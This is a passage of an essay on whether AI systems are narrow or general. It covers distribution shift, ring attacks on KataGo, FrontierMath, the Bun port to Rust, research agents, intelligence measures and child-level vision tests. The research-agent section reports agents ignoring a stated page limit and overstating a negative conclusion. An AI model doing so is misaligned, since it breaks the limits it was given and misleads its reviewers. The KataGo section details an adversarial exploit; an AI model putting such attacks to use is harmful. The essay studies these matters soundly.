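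ObjectNet, a collection of photographs introduced in 2019, produced a much bigger drop. Andrei Barbu and colleagues asked people to photograph household objects at home in unlikely rooms, from odd angles and in unusual positions, such as a chair lying on its back. Photographers seldom take such pictures, so ObjectNet mainly tests views that are rare in training, though the backgrounds are new too. Classifiers scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet.

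Broader training has since recovered most of this loss. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web. OpenAI compared it with a network trained only on ImageNet. Both labelled 76.2% of the ImageNet test pictures correctly, but on ObjectNet CLIP scored 72.3% and the other network 32.6%.

CLIP may have learned to recognise chairs in general, or the web may contain plenty of overturned chairs. *LAION-C* (2025) addressed this question by distorting pictures in six ways that are unlikely to occur even in a huge web collection. The distortions were hard for current models, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers. So exposure to the same kind of picture can't fully explain the models' success, at least in image recognition. Researchers still use the older collections. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) tests CLIP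 on ImageNetV2, and *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) uses ObjectNet to check a method for predicting when a classifier is wrong.

### Beating a superhuman Go program with bad Go

The most surprising failures come from Go, where researchers left the rules and the appearance of the board unchanged. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, but with a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. Shin had asked for the head start because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as Son reported in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*.

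In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict its replies. The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into ending the game too early. The researchers blocked that trick and trained another, which won 97.3% of 1,000 games. KataGo was running 4,096 simulations a move, enough to play much better than any human.

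The adversary is a poor player that loses to amateurs. It places a small group of stones, lets KataGo form a ring around them, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them, and often rates its chance of winning above 99% until one move before the capture. More search helps only a little. With 10 million simulations a move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

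People can do this too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program, without a computer's help. He also won after giving it nine free stones, an advantage with which a professional would beat practically anyone. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy.

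KataGo probably misjudged such rings because they almost never came up in its training. A comment in the online discussion *Go has been un-solved* estimates that they arose in much less than a few tenths of a percent of its practice games, too rarely for the network to learn to judge them reliably. KataGo practises against itself, so its opponent misjudges the rings too, and neither side exploits the mistake.

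If the problem is that these positions are rare, more practice with them should help. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games from ring positions, and soon the original adversary almost never won. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against this defence and two others. One was nine rounds of training an attacker and then retraining KataGo against it. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a network that compares distant parts of the board directly instead of sliding small filters across it.

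| Program attacked | Simulations per move | Games won by a new ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, practice from ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such practice | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences had some effect. After the nine rounds, an attacker that had played no part in them won 81% of games at 512 simulations a move but only 4% at 4,096. The December 2023 network lost 27% of its games at 65,536 simulations, according to the researchers' summary, *Beyond the Board*. But retraining against one attack gave little protection against the next, which usually took far less computing than the defence had. Most of the new attacks were still rings, with a different size or different stones inside. To a human,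 these variants look much alike and are equally easy to answer. The vision transformer's failure also makes it unlikely that the small sliding filters caused the weakness, so the remaining explanations are self-play or something about deep networks in general.

### People fail under change too

Human experts also depend on familiar patterns. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed people a chess position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. When the position came from the middle of a real game, with about 25 pieces, a master placed about 16 of them correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognise groups of pieces they have seen many times before, rather than having better memories in general. A random board contains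 hardly any of these groups.

A loss after a change in the task, then, doesn't always prove that a program never had the skill, because the same reasoning would show that the master never had it either. Shin's first game against KataGo, which he lost, is a similar case. On its second move, KataGo approached one of his corners in an unusual way. Shin thought the move was slightly bad, perhaps a one-point mistake, but he said it made a month of preparation useless.

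But the random board took away only the master's advantage in remembering. He still knew how the pieces move and could presumably have played the position better than a beginner. Shin stayed ahead until around move 103. The PPO agent, in contrast, lost nearly all its skill at Breakout when two objects changed colour, and KataGo lost to a player that amateurs beat.

People also recover faster. Tseng and colleagues point out that it is easy to explain to a novice how to defend against the ring attack, but KataGo still fell for variants of it after extensive extra practice. This is partly because KataGo is designed so that its weights don't change while it plays, which means it can lose the same way a hundred times in a row. A person who had lost one ring of stones would probably start watching for others.

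### General methods and narrow systems

A learning method can work on many tasks even if the agents it trains fail in these ways. AlphaZero's method mastered chess, shogi and Go, and PPO can learn dozens of Atari games. Blüml and colleagues distinguish designing one algorithm that works on many tasks from producing a trained agent that copes with variations of its task. Researchers have come much further with the first.

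Programs that learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, usually need an expert to adjust their settings for each new task, such as how far to shift the weights after each error. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, describes DreamerV3, which used the same settings for more than 150 tasks. It learns to predict what will happen after each action, then practises on predicted sequences of events instead of relying only on real ones. The tasks included Atari games, simulated robots and the building game Minecraft, where DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds without any human examples.

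That makes the method general, but each task had its own training run, as each board game did for AlphaZero. The network that finds diamonds in Minecraft can't play Pong. A general method can be applied to many tasks by retraining, but that doesn't produce a general system, which could do many tasks with the same weights.

Breakout with a red ball is exactly as closed as the ordinary game, and PPO could very probably master it if trained on it. The agent failed because its training had covered only one colour scheme. The narrowness account should therefore require more than a closed task. The program's training must also have covered the situations it will meet, or been broad enough for what it learned to carry over, as CLIP's was for chairs lying on their backs.

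## Are general-purpose models still narrow?

Unlike AlphaZero or DreamerV3, a general-purpose model needs no new training run for each task. If earlier systems failed at most tasks only because each system was narrow, general-purpose models should succeed at those tasks.

People were arguing about which tasks would be hard for general-purpose models before any existed. In September 2014, in the comments on *Superintelligence Reading Group*, Katja Grace discussed Knuth's remark that AI had succeeded at thinking but failed at what people do without thinking. She pointed out that some activities clearly involve a lot of thinking, such as theorising about the world or winning political struggles, but that researchers had hardly tried to automate them. She guessed that these activities also depend on some of the skills people use without thinking, and asked whether they would prove easy to automate.

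Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed somewhat with Knuth. He guessed that people do far less computation when they think than when they see. He thought the hard part was knowing which computation to do. He compared this to working out how a chess program should play, rather than running it, and thought this work could not yet be automated.

Sebastian Hagen replied that AI had not taken over mathematics research, programming or debugging, although none of them needs the complicated unconscious processes behind sensing and moving. He took this as a sign that thinking itself was hard for AI. Jonathan Gossage objected that writing and debugging code was the easy part of programming compared with determining what the program needed to do.

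### Mathematics and programming since 2014

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tier 4, the highest, as research-level mathematics. The hardest problems may take a specialist several days.

These are expert tasks, but they are closed, meaning that each calls for a definite answer that a computer can mark right or wrong. The model can reason at length and run its own calculations, but it must then submit a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number.

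| Best or notable result | Problem set | Score on Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at the launch, July 2025 | Original | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% |

The middle two scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported the other two in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The last score, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%, is 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. QbitAI also reported that the model later solved the remaining problem, which no AI had solved before, and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

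Models probably improved less than the table's rise from 38% to 97.6% suggests, because many of the original problems were faulty. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a review that ended in June 2026 led to corrections in 12 of the 50 problems and the removal of seven more. A model that solved one of these correctly might have got no credit, so the older scores are likely to be too low.

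OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. Leaked answers would have raised scores on those 28. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of them and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen, though the difference could be due to chance. This suggests that leaked answers didn't inflate GPT-5.4 Pro's score, but the comparison doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra.

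The mathematicians who wrote these problems already knew the answers. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested GPT-6 Astra on 68 problems that nobody had solved, and the model scored 3%.

Hagen's other example was programming. Bun is a widely used tool for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers mostly have to manage the release of memory themselves. Bun mixed this with JavaScript's automatic memory management, and the combination kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days.

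Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. At the busiest point, about 64 copies of the model were working at once. At least two other copies looked for reasons each piece of code was wrong, and they saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning. About two minutes into the main run, the copies began interfering with each other's unsaved work, and Sumner had the instructions rewritten to forbid the commands that caused it.

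None of the translated code worked at first. Further rounds fixed the Rust compiler errors and then the failures in Bun's own tests, until every test passed. The tests make more than a million checks on each of Linux, macOS and Windows. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

The port broke at least 19 things that had worked before, and all have since been fixed. Most of the failures came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, a check that a condition holds always runs in Zig, but the Rust version is left out of the finished program, and in one place this also removed a necessary step.

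Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used one of Anthropic's models before its release, so he has an interest in the story. Part of his account has outside support. Willison (2026) found a version of Bun that had not yet been released in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This fits Sumner's claim that Claude Code was already running on the Rust version.

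The port is huge but unusually well defined. The new program had to do what the old one did, and the tests could catch a bad translation because they didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. Sumner chose the goal and the language, and he decided to translate everything at once and stay close to the original. Gossage had called decisions like these the hard part.

### The same kind of model on open research

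Research questions rarely come with tests for checking the answer, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked people who had already spent months on a question to judge the machine's answer. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. They gave each question to an agent, which is a model running inside a program that lets it issue commands, keep notes and start helper copies of itself. The agent wrote its own paper on each question, and one or more of the original researchers reviewed it as a conference submission.

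One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data that differ from the data it was built to handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for renting processors, and full web access.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from one bug in the surrounding program. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, an agent found the cause and fixed it. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

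The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own first ideas, but that the agents went wrong after early experiments failed. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It had more than 100 hours left to design better tests or start again, but instead it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this inference "a huge leap".

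A helper copy reviewed each of the agents' drafts as a conference referee would, and over many rounds it never recommended acceptance. Many of its complaints matched those the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less, but they didn't change the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both wrote papers that exceeded the conference's page limit, though they had been told about it.

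Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that a machine had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper and could not just report that they had failed, which may have pushed one of them towards its negative result. The team acknowledges in the paper that some of its leading members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and GPT-6 Astra came out after the study.

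The results changed little, though, when the team repeated the table experiment with a different model and software, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent program, Codex. The model did better in finding a real dataset, but its experiments were again too small to settle anything, and it contributed nothing new. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing.

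These results fit the narrowness account better than the reversal account. Research and programming are both expert tasks, yet within the same six days the agents did well at programming and badly at research. The engineering was still partly open-ended, since nobody gave the agent a list of possible causes of the crash or possible repairs. But the agent had a clear test of success, which was whether the machine ran. The Bun port was similar, since there are many ways to write a program and any version that works passes the tests. For general-purpose models, a clear test seems to matter more than fixed rules or a known set of actions.

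The creativity account also explains these failures, since the agents stopped looking for new approaches when the old ones failed. Kirgis and colleagues think a lack of creative problem solving is part of the explanation, but some of the team blame faulty reasoning or an early commitment the agents couldn't abandon. Two runs and a repeat are too few to tell which is right. The research was open-ended and also required new ideas, so it doesn't help distinguish the two accounts.

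Christiano's reply to Grace has held up better than Hagen's. A model working on a FrontierMath problem has to decide which calculations to try, so machines can now do what Christiano thought was out of reach, at least when the question is precise and has a definite answer. In the research study, though, the agents still struggled mainly to know which computation to do, in this case which experiment would answer the question. Hagen was right about the machines of 2014, but programming has turned out to be a poor example of something hard for AI.

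### Two ways to measure generality

A model that does so well at mathematics and programming is clearly broader than a chess program, but it is difficult to say by how much. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that adds up a system's performance over every possible environment:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π is the system we are measuring. (AlphaZero's visit shares used the same letter, but there is no connection.)
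- μ is an environment, meaning anything the system can act in and get rewards from, such as a game. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is at most 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward the system can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so it measures how complex the environment is.

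The factor 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> weights each environment, halving with every extra bit of K(μ). A system therefore gains most from doing well in simple environments, but it needs to do well in many to get a high total. A chess program would score close to zero, because chess is only one term in an infinite sum. No general procedure can calculate K, so nobody can calculate the exact total for a real system.

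François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to measuring skill alone, because developers can buy skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill. His full formula averages over many tasks and courses of training, but for one task, learned to a fixed standard, the main idea is

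efficiency = *D* / (*P* + *E*)

*P* is how much of the solution the system had at the start, and *E* is how much relevant information it took in while learning. (This *E* is unrelated to Legg and Hutter's set.) *D* is the difficulty of the generalisation, or how much of what the test demands goes beyond what the system already had or could have got from training. A system scores well if it handles difficult generalisations with little prior knowledge and practice.

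The two measures can give different results. Suppose a hypothetical System A has very broad training, while System B knows little but learns fast. This example has only three environments, to keep the sum short.

| Environment | K | Weight | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Second | 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Third | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A's total is 0.45 + 0.2 + 0.025 = 0.675, and B's is 0.2 + 0.125 + 0.1125 = 0.4375, so A is more intelligent by Legg and Hutter's measure.

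Now suppose both learn a new card game to the same standard. A has seen thousands of similar games, so it starts with most of the solution and finds little in the test new. Its numbers might be *P* = 0.8, *E* = 0.2 and *D* = 0.1, which gives an efficiency of 0.1. B starts with almost none of the solution, so its numbers might be *P* = 0.1, *E* = 0.5 and *D* = 0.6, which gives 1.0. B scores ten times as high on Chollet's measure, although A may well be more useful to someone who wants a card player today.

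General-purpose models bring enormous knowledge to nearly every task, but some evidence suggests they learn slowly from their own experience. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which Epoch researchers had several leading models play a complex board game repeatedly and keep notes on what they learned. After 30 games, the models had not improved. Chollet designed his ARC-AGI puzzles to test this kind of learning with as little help from prior knowledge as possible.

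In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that no single number can measure how intelligent a system is. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to reach goals in an environment, and consider it more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. There are a vast number of both, and no correct way to weigh them against each other. If one formula gives a system a score of 3.56, another formula that is about as plausible will give it a very different score.

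Legg and Hutter's weights depend on the choice of programming language, even though they come from complexity and not from anyone's opinion about which tasks matter. The shortest program for an environment can be longer in one language than in another. In the example, a different language might make the third environment the simplest and the first the most complex. Exchanging their weights lowers A's total to 0.4125 and raises B's to 0.625, which reverses the ranking. Changing the language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can easily be large enough to reorder two real systems.

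Some comparisons are still clear. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Changing how much each task counts can reverse a ranking only when each system is better at something that could count for a lot. A chess engine is better than a language model at chess and perhaps a few related tasks, so it would rank as more general only if chess counted for almost everything.

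### A collection of narrow skills?

A sceptic can still argue that a general-purpose model is narrow. Its makers trained it on most of the text they could get, so it may just have thousands of narrow skills, one for each kind of task in its training data. If so, it would fail on tasks unlike those, just as the Breakout agent failed when the ball turned red.

The objection depends on how the system learned to do its tasks. In a task-based approach, developers train a system on each task they want it to do, as they did with AlphaZero. In a generalisation-based approach, the system uses what it learned from other tasks to do new ones, with little or no training on the new tasks. People mostly work in the second way, since neither evolution nor childhood prepares them specifically for jobs such as accountancy. The distinction is a matter of degree, because a new task always resembles some old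 one.

The difference between task-based and generalisation-based systems matters most for jobs that supply too little data for direct training. A chief executive's decisions depend on the company's industry, staff and rivals, and on how these are likely to change. No simulator covers all that, and there have been far too few chief executives to supply the millions of examples that trial-and-error learning usually needs. A task-based system would probably never get enough practice, but a generalisation-based system could apply what it had learned elsewhere about people, planning and business.

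Large language models began as a clear case of generalisation. OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, only to predict the next word, yet it set records on several language tests it had not been trained for. The models of 2026 are a less clear case, because their makers also use reinforcement learning on many problems with checkable answers, especially in mathematics and programming, and the models are strongest in those areas.

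General-purpose models do more than repeat solutions they have seen. The FrontierMath problems were unpublished, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 11 of the 20 that even OpenAI had not seen. Nobody had translated Bun into Rust before. In the research study, the agents ran experiments on questions whose answers were not on the web.

A milder version of the objection is harder to dismiss, which is that the models may generalise well, but only to tasks fairly close to those in their training. Translating Bun requires knowing a lot of Rust and fixing errors that a compiler reports, and the model had surely practised both a lot. Deciding after a week of failures that the whole plan is wrong is probably much rarer in the training data and harder for a training program to reward. The agents' record is what one would expect if this version were true, but also if the models lacked creativity, so it doesn't confirm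 the objection.

Developers could also try to build a general system by joining specialists together, but the essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* warns that this might work badly. It describes imaginary systems scored out of 100 for social, spatial and scientific ability, and defines a system's power as the product of the three scores. An even (10, 10, 10) has a power of 1,000, while a lopsided (100, 5, 5) has 2,500, so if both take the same effort to build, the specialist is the better choice. Joining (100, 5, 5) to (5, 100, 5) might produce only (21, 21, 5), because the parts can't make good use of each other's results.

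The essay's numbers are invented and only illustrate what could happen. Its argument from history is also out of date. It suggested lowering expectations of general intelligence because the field had made great progress in narrow areas and very little in general ones, which was fair at the time. A single network trained on many kinds of text now avoids much of the problem of joining parts, because it learns all its skills in the same set of weights. The research agents show the benefit, since one model read papers, wrote code, repaired machines and drafted the results.

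### Are people general?

Whether a limit on generalisation makes a system narrow depends partly on what we compare it with. The essay on general intelligence argues that people are far from general themselves. They can solve many problems presented in a form that suits human learning, but would be nearly hopeless at predicting what a complicated, randomly chosen computer program will do. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could do this, so it's unreasonable to expect it of any intelligence.

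Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there is no sharp break between narrow and general intelligence. People can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, sense electric fields in water or survive in most of the universe. They learn language easily and find abstract logic hard, which reflects their evolutionary history. AI has a different pattern, with superhuman ability beside errors hardly any human would make. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this "strange intelligence" and find it no more surprising than the human pattern. On their view, a bizarre mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions prove that people lack it, and a high score on an intelligence test doesn't prove that a system has it.

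In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said publicly that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would do well at every possible problem, which nobody claims of people, while a general one only has to be able to learn a very wide range of things, as people can.

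In LeCun's sense of "narrow," both language models and people are narrow, so narrowness doesn't explain why one succeeds where the other fails. In Hassabis's sense, models could still be narrower than people, and the research study gives some idea of how. The human researchers started with hypotheses much like the agents' but had months to work and far more computing power. However, the agents left most of their budgets unused, so a shortage of resources can't be the whole reason the humans got further.

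## How do AI systems do on tests that animals and small children pass?

The systems that matched people at recognising faces and photographs had each been trained for that one closed task. A tougher test is to give a system an easy task it has not been trained for, as a psychologist would with an animal. In 2019 Crosby and Beyret, of Imperial College London, announced a competition to test systems this way, writing that AI had made great progress on the hard problems and that it was "now time to tackle the easy ones."

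### Testing without language

Comparative psychologists compare the minds of different species. Animals can't say what they know, so the psychologists usually put food somewhere hard to reach and watch how an animal tries to get it.

Some of these tests check for object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight. The experimenter lets the animal see food go into one of several cups, then lets it choose a cup. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers have given versions of this test to infants, several species of primate and four species of parrot. In the detour task, the food is inside a tube, usually a transparent one with open ends. An animal that reaches straight for the food hits the wall of the tube, so it has to hold back and go round to one of the ends.

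*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper with the same main title, gives three rules for designing such tests. The task should rely only on basic abilities the animal is known to have, such as moving about and wanting food. It should be impossible without the skill the experimenter wants to measure. The experimenter should also remove or control for other ways of succeeding, such as smelling the food. Even with these precautions, researchers disagree about how animals and infants keep track of hidden objects.

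Psychologists also care most about an animal's first attempt at a new kind of problem, because practice on similar problems could explain a later success. AI researchers have usually tested a program on new examples of the same problem it trained on. Beyret and colleagues trained one program on small random mazes and another only on arenas with walls scattered about. The first solved 99% of new small random mazes, and the second solved 64%. On circular mazes, which neither had seen, they solved 41% and 39%, so the first program had learned very little about mazes in general from its practice.

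### The Animal-AI Testbed

Beyret and colleagues built a simulated arena in which a program could take the place of the animal. The program controls a ball that can roll forwards or backwards and turn left or right. It receives images from a single camera and a reading of its own speed. Green and yellow balls are food, and red balls and red patches of floor are harmful. The score falls slowly with time, so reaching food sooner gives a higher score.

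The Animal-AI Testbed is a set of 300 tests in this arena, 30 at each of ten levels. Each test comes in three variants, which might differ in where the program starts or how large the food is.

| Level | What the program has to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | Reach food in an open arena |
| 2. Preferences | Choose the better reward, for example in a Y-shaped maze |
| 3. Static obstacles | Find a way around or over walls and ramps |
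| 4. Avoidance | Reach food without touching anything harmful |
| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | Work out where food must be from where it isn't, or get it down from another object |
| 6. Generalisation | Solve earlier kinds of test with different colours |
| 7. Internal modelling | Solve earlier kinds of test while the lights go on and off |
| 8. Object permanence and working memory | Keep track of food that goes behind something |
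| 9. Numerosity and advanced preferences | Choose the larger amount of food |
| 10. Causal reasoning | Move blocks or other objects to get at the food |

Nematode worms can pass some of the easiest tests, but the only animals that have solved the hardest are species such as crows and chimpanzees.

More than 60 teams entered the 2019 competition. They could train their programs in any arenas they liked, but the organisers kept the tests secret until the end. At the halfway point, the leading programs scored about 40%. They did best at navigation and choosing between rewards, which resemble the usual problems in reinforcement learning, and worst at tests of abilities such as object permanence. In the final results on the organisers' site, Animal-AI Olympics, the best program passed 61 of the 69 Y-shaped maze tests, and the top ten averaged 76% on them.

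Voudouris and colleagues later ran four more programs through the tests to see where they would have finished among 64 entrants. DreamerV3, which had learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, would have come 25th. It had trained on one variant of every test, which no entrant had been able to do. A standard version of PPO with the same training would have come 61st, one place below a program that moved at random. But the winner and runner-up were also versions of PPO, which their makers had modified and trained in arenas of their own design. The choice of training arenas may therefore have mattered as much as the learning method, and the ranking isn't enough to separate their effects.

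The fourth program learned nothing. It followed a few handwritten rules, such as heading for any food its sensors detected and swerving at random when stuck, and it would have come 27th. It did well at level 7, which is supposed to require remembering the arena after the lights go out. Its sensors may have kept working in the dark, since the simulation turns out the lights by blacking out the camera image, which this program didn't use. If so, level 7 didn't meet the requirement that a test be impossible without the skill it measures, at least for this program.

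### Children and language models in the arena

In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) compared the entrants with 59 children aged 6 to 10, who each played 40 of the tests, four from each level. The children did significantly better overall than the best programs, though the top two programs matched them at choosing between rewards and beat them at fetching food in the open.

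The children also struggled with levels 8, 9 and 10. Six-year-olds have known for years that hidden objects still exist, so when they fail level 8, the cause must usually be something else, such as clumsy steering or forgetting which way the ball went. A program could fail for similar reasons, so a low score at this level doesn't by itself show that it lacks object permanence.

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*, gave the children's 40 tests to three general-purpose models in the same arena: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models had no special training for the arena and got three attempts at each test. A model received a picture, wrote a short script of commands such as "go forward ten units" or "turn right 90 degrees", and got a new picture once the ball had finished moving.

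The models passed some of the tests at the first two levels and very few after that. They did not do better than the top ten competition programs at any level, and the children beat them throughout. A worked example of a simple test, with pictures, made no clear difference on the first three levels.

The controls put the models at a serious disadvantage. A child could react at every moment, but a model saw nothing while its script was running, so it could turn all the way round and miss food that was off to one side. Models often lined up almost correctly with the food and rolled just past it. A model could write only 30 scripts per test and started each test with no memory of the last one. The children had watched a two-minute introduction and could improve over all 40 tests. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that on some tests the difficulty of steering may have outweighed the problem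 they wanted to study. These models are also more than two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to what models can do in 2026.

### KidVis

One way to avoid the steering problem is to show a model a picture and ask a question about it. This is an ordinary use of vision-language models, general-purpose models that accept images and text.

In *KidVis*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled ten kinds of visual task that they thought a child of six or seven should be able to do, with 50 multiple-choice questions for each. The tasks include finding a shape hidden among crossing lines, choosing the missing piece of a jigsaw and following one thread through a tangle. Three children aged 6 and 7 averaged 95.3 out of 100. GPT-5, the best of 20 models, scored 67.3, and most of the freely downloadable models scored between 24 and 39.

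In one task, models have to count body parts in pictures, including the legs of a cat that has five. They often answer four. The mistake isn't necessarily due to poor vision, since a leg takes up a large part of the picture. Apparently, the models rely more on having learned that cats have four legs than on what the picture shows. The PPO agent in Pong relied on a similar shortcut.

GPT-5 did worse still on tasks that required visual tracking, such as following lines, where it scored 48 compared with the children's 96. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause is how models take in images. A typical model cuts the picture into small squares and converts each one into a list of numbers, which could break a continuous line into pieces that the model can't reliably rejoin. They did not test this explanation.

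They also argue that making models larger does little for basic vision, because the larger versions of three freely available models did hardly better than the smaller ones. But GPT-4o scored 40.1, 27 points less than GPT-5, which came out about 15 months later. Some change between the two models clearly helped, whether or not it was size.

Some of the KidVis tasks probably don't test instinctive skills. One of the ten is reading a clock, which children learn at school, often at about this age. In another, they find the numbers in a jumbled grid in ascending order. Three children are also too few to show what is typical at that age, particularly if they were good at puzzles. A larger group might well average less than 95, though it would probably still beat a model that scored 67.

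### ActiveVision

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a much harder test for models, called ActiveVision. It is based on the fact that people rarely take in a complicated picture at a glance. They look at one part, form a guess, and look back to check it. The test has 17 tasks that are very difficult to do any other way, with five pictures for each.

In one task, the picture shows a rope that loops over itself many times, with labelled points along it. The viewer has to say which points they would pass when following the rope from one end to the other. A short description such as "a tangled rope on driftwood" leaves out everything the answer depends on, so the viewer has to keep looking at the picture. Other tasks involve counting the separate fields in an aerial photograph or finding which of several outlines differ between two panels.

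A program first draws the exact shapes, which determines the correct answer, and an image generator then turns the drawing into something like a photograph. The generator could have moved a line and made the official answer wrong. People agreed with the official answers about 96% of the time, so this can't have happened often.

The table shows how many of the 85 questions each model answered correctly. In the second column, the model had only the picture. In the third, it worked as an agent that could write and run programs to analyse the picture and look at the results.

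| | Picture only | With its own programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9 (10.6%) | 32 (37.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 (2.4%) | 21 (24.7%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 (3.5%) | 43 (50.6%) |
| Three people, average | 81.7 (96.1%) | not applicable |

Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash also took the picture-only test, and none got more than seven right. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Raising its reasoning from the lowest setting to the highest improved its score only from two correct answers to nine, while the cost of each question rose almost a hundredfold. It also got two right when given the questions without the pictures, so the pictures didn't measurably help it at the lowest setting.

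In the rope task, none of the six models got any answers right, while the three people got them all right. The models' routes usually went wrong within the first step or two. Zhang and colleagues looked at 18 runs on the three tasks that require listing things in order along a path, and found that no model followed any path correctly to the end. When counting, the models missed a larger share of the objects in more crowded pictures.

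In two of the comparison tasks, the model had to list the differences between two panels. GPT-5.5 missed 73% of the real differences at its lowest reasoning setting. At the medium setting and above, it answered "none" nearly every time and missed them all, apparently because the extra reasoning made it more cautious.

An answer counts only if it is exactly right. A count of 11 instead of 12 scores zero, so the figures understate what the models can see. This can't explain much of the gap, however, because the same rule applied to the people, who needed about 34 seconds per question. Zhang and colleagues tested only three people and describe them simply as participants, so ActiveVision compares models with people in general, not with children. All three scored above 94%, and a different three would be very unlikely to score anywhere near 10%.

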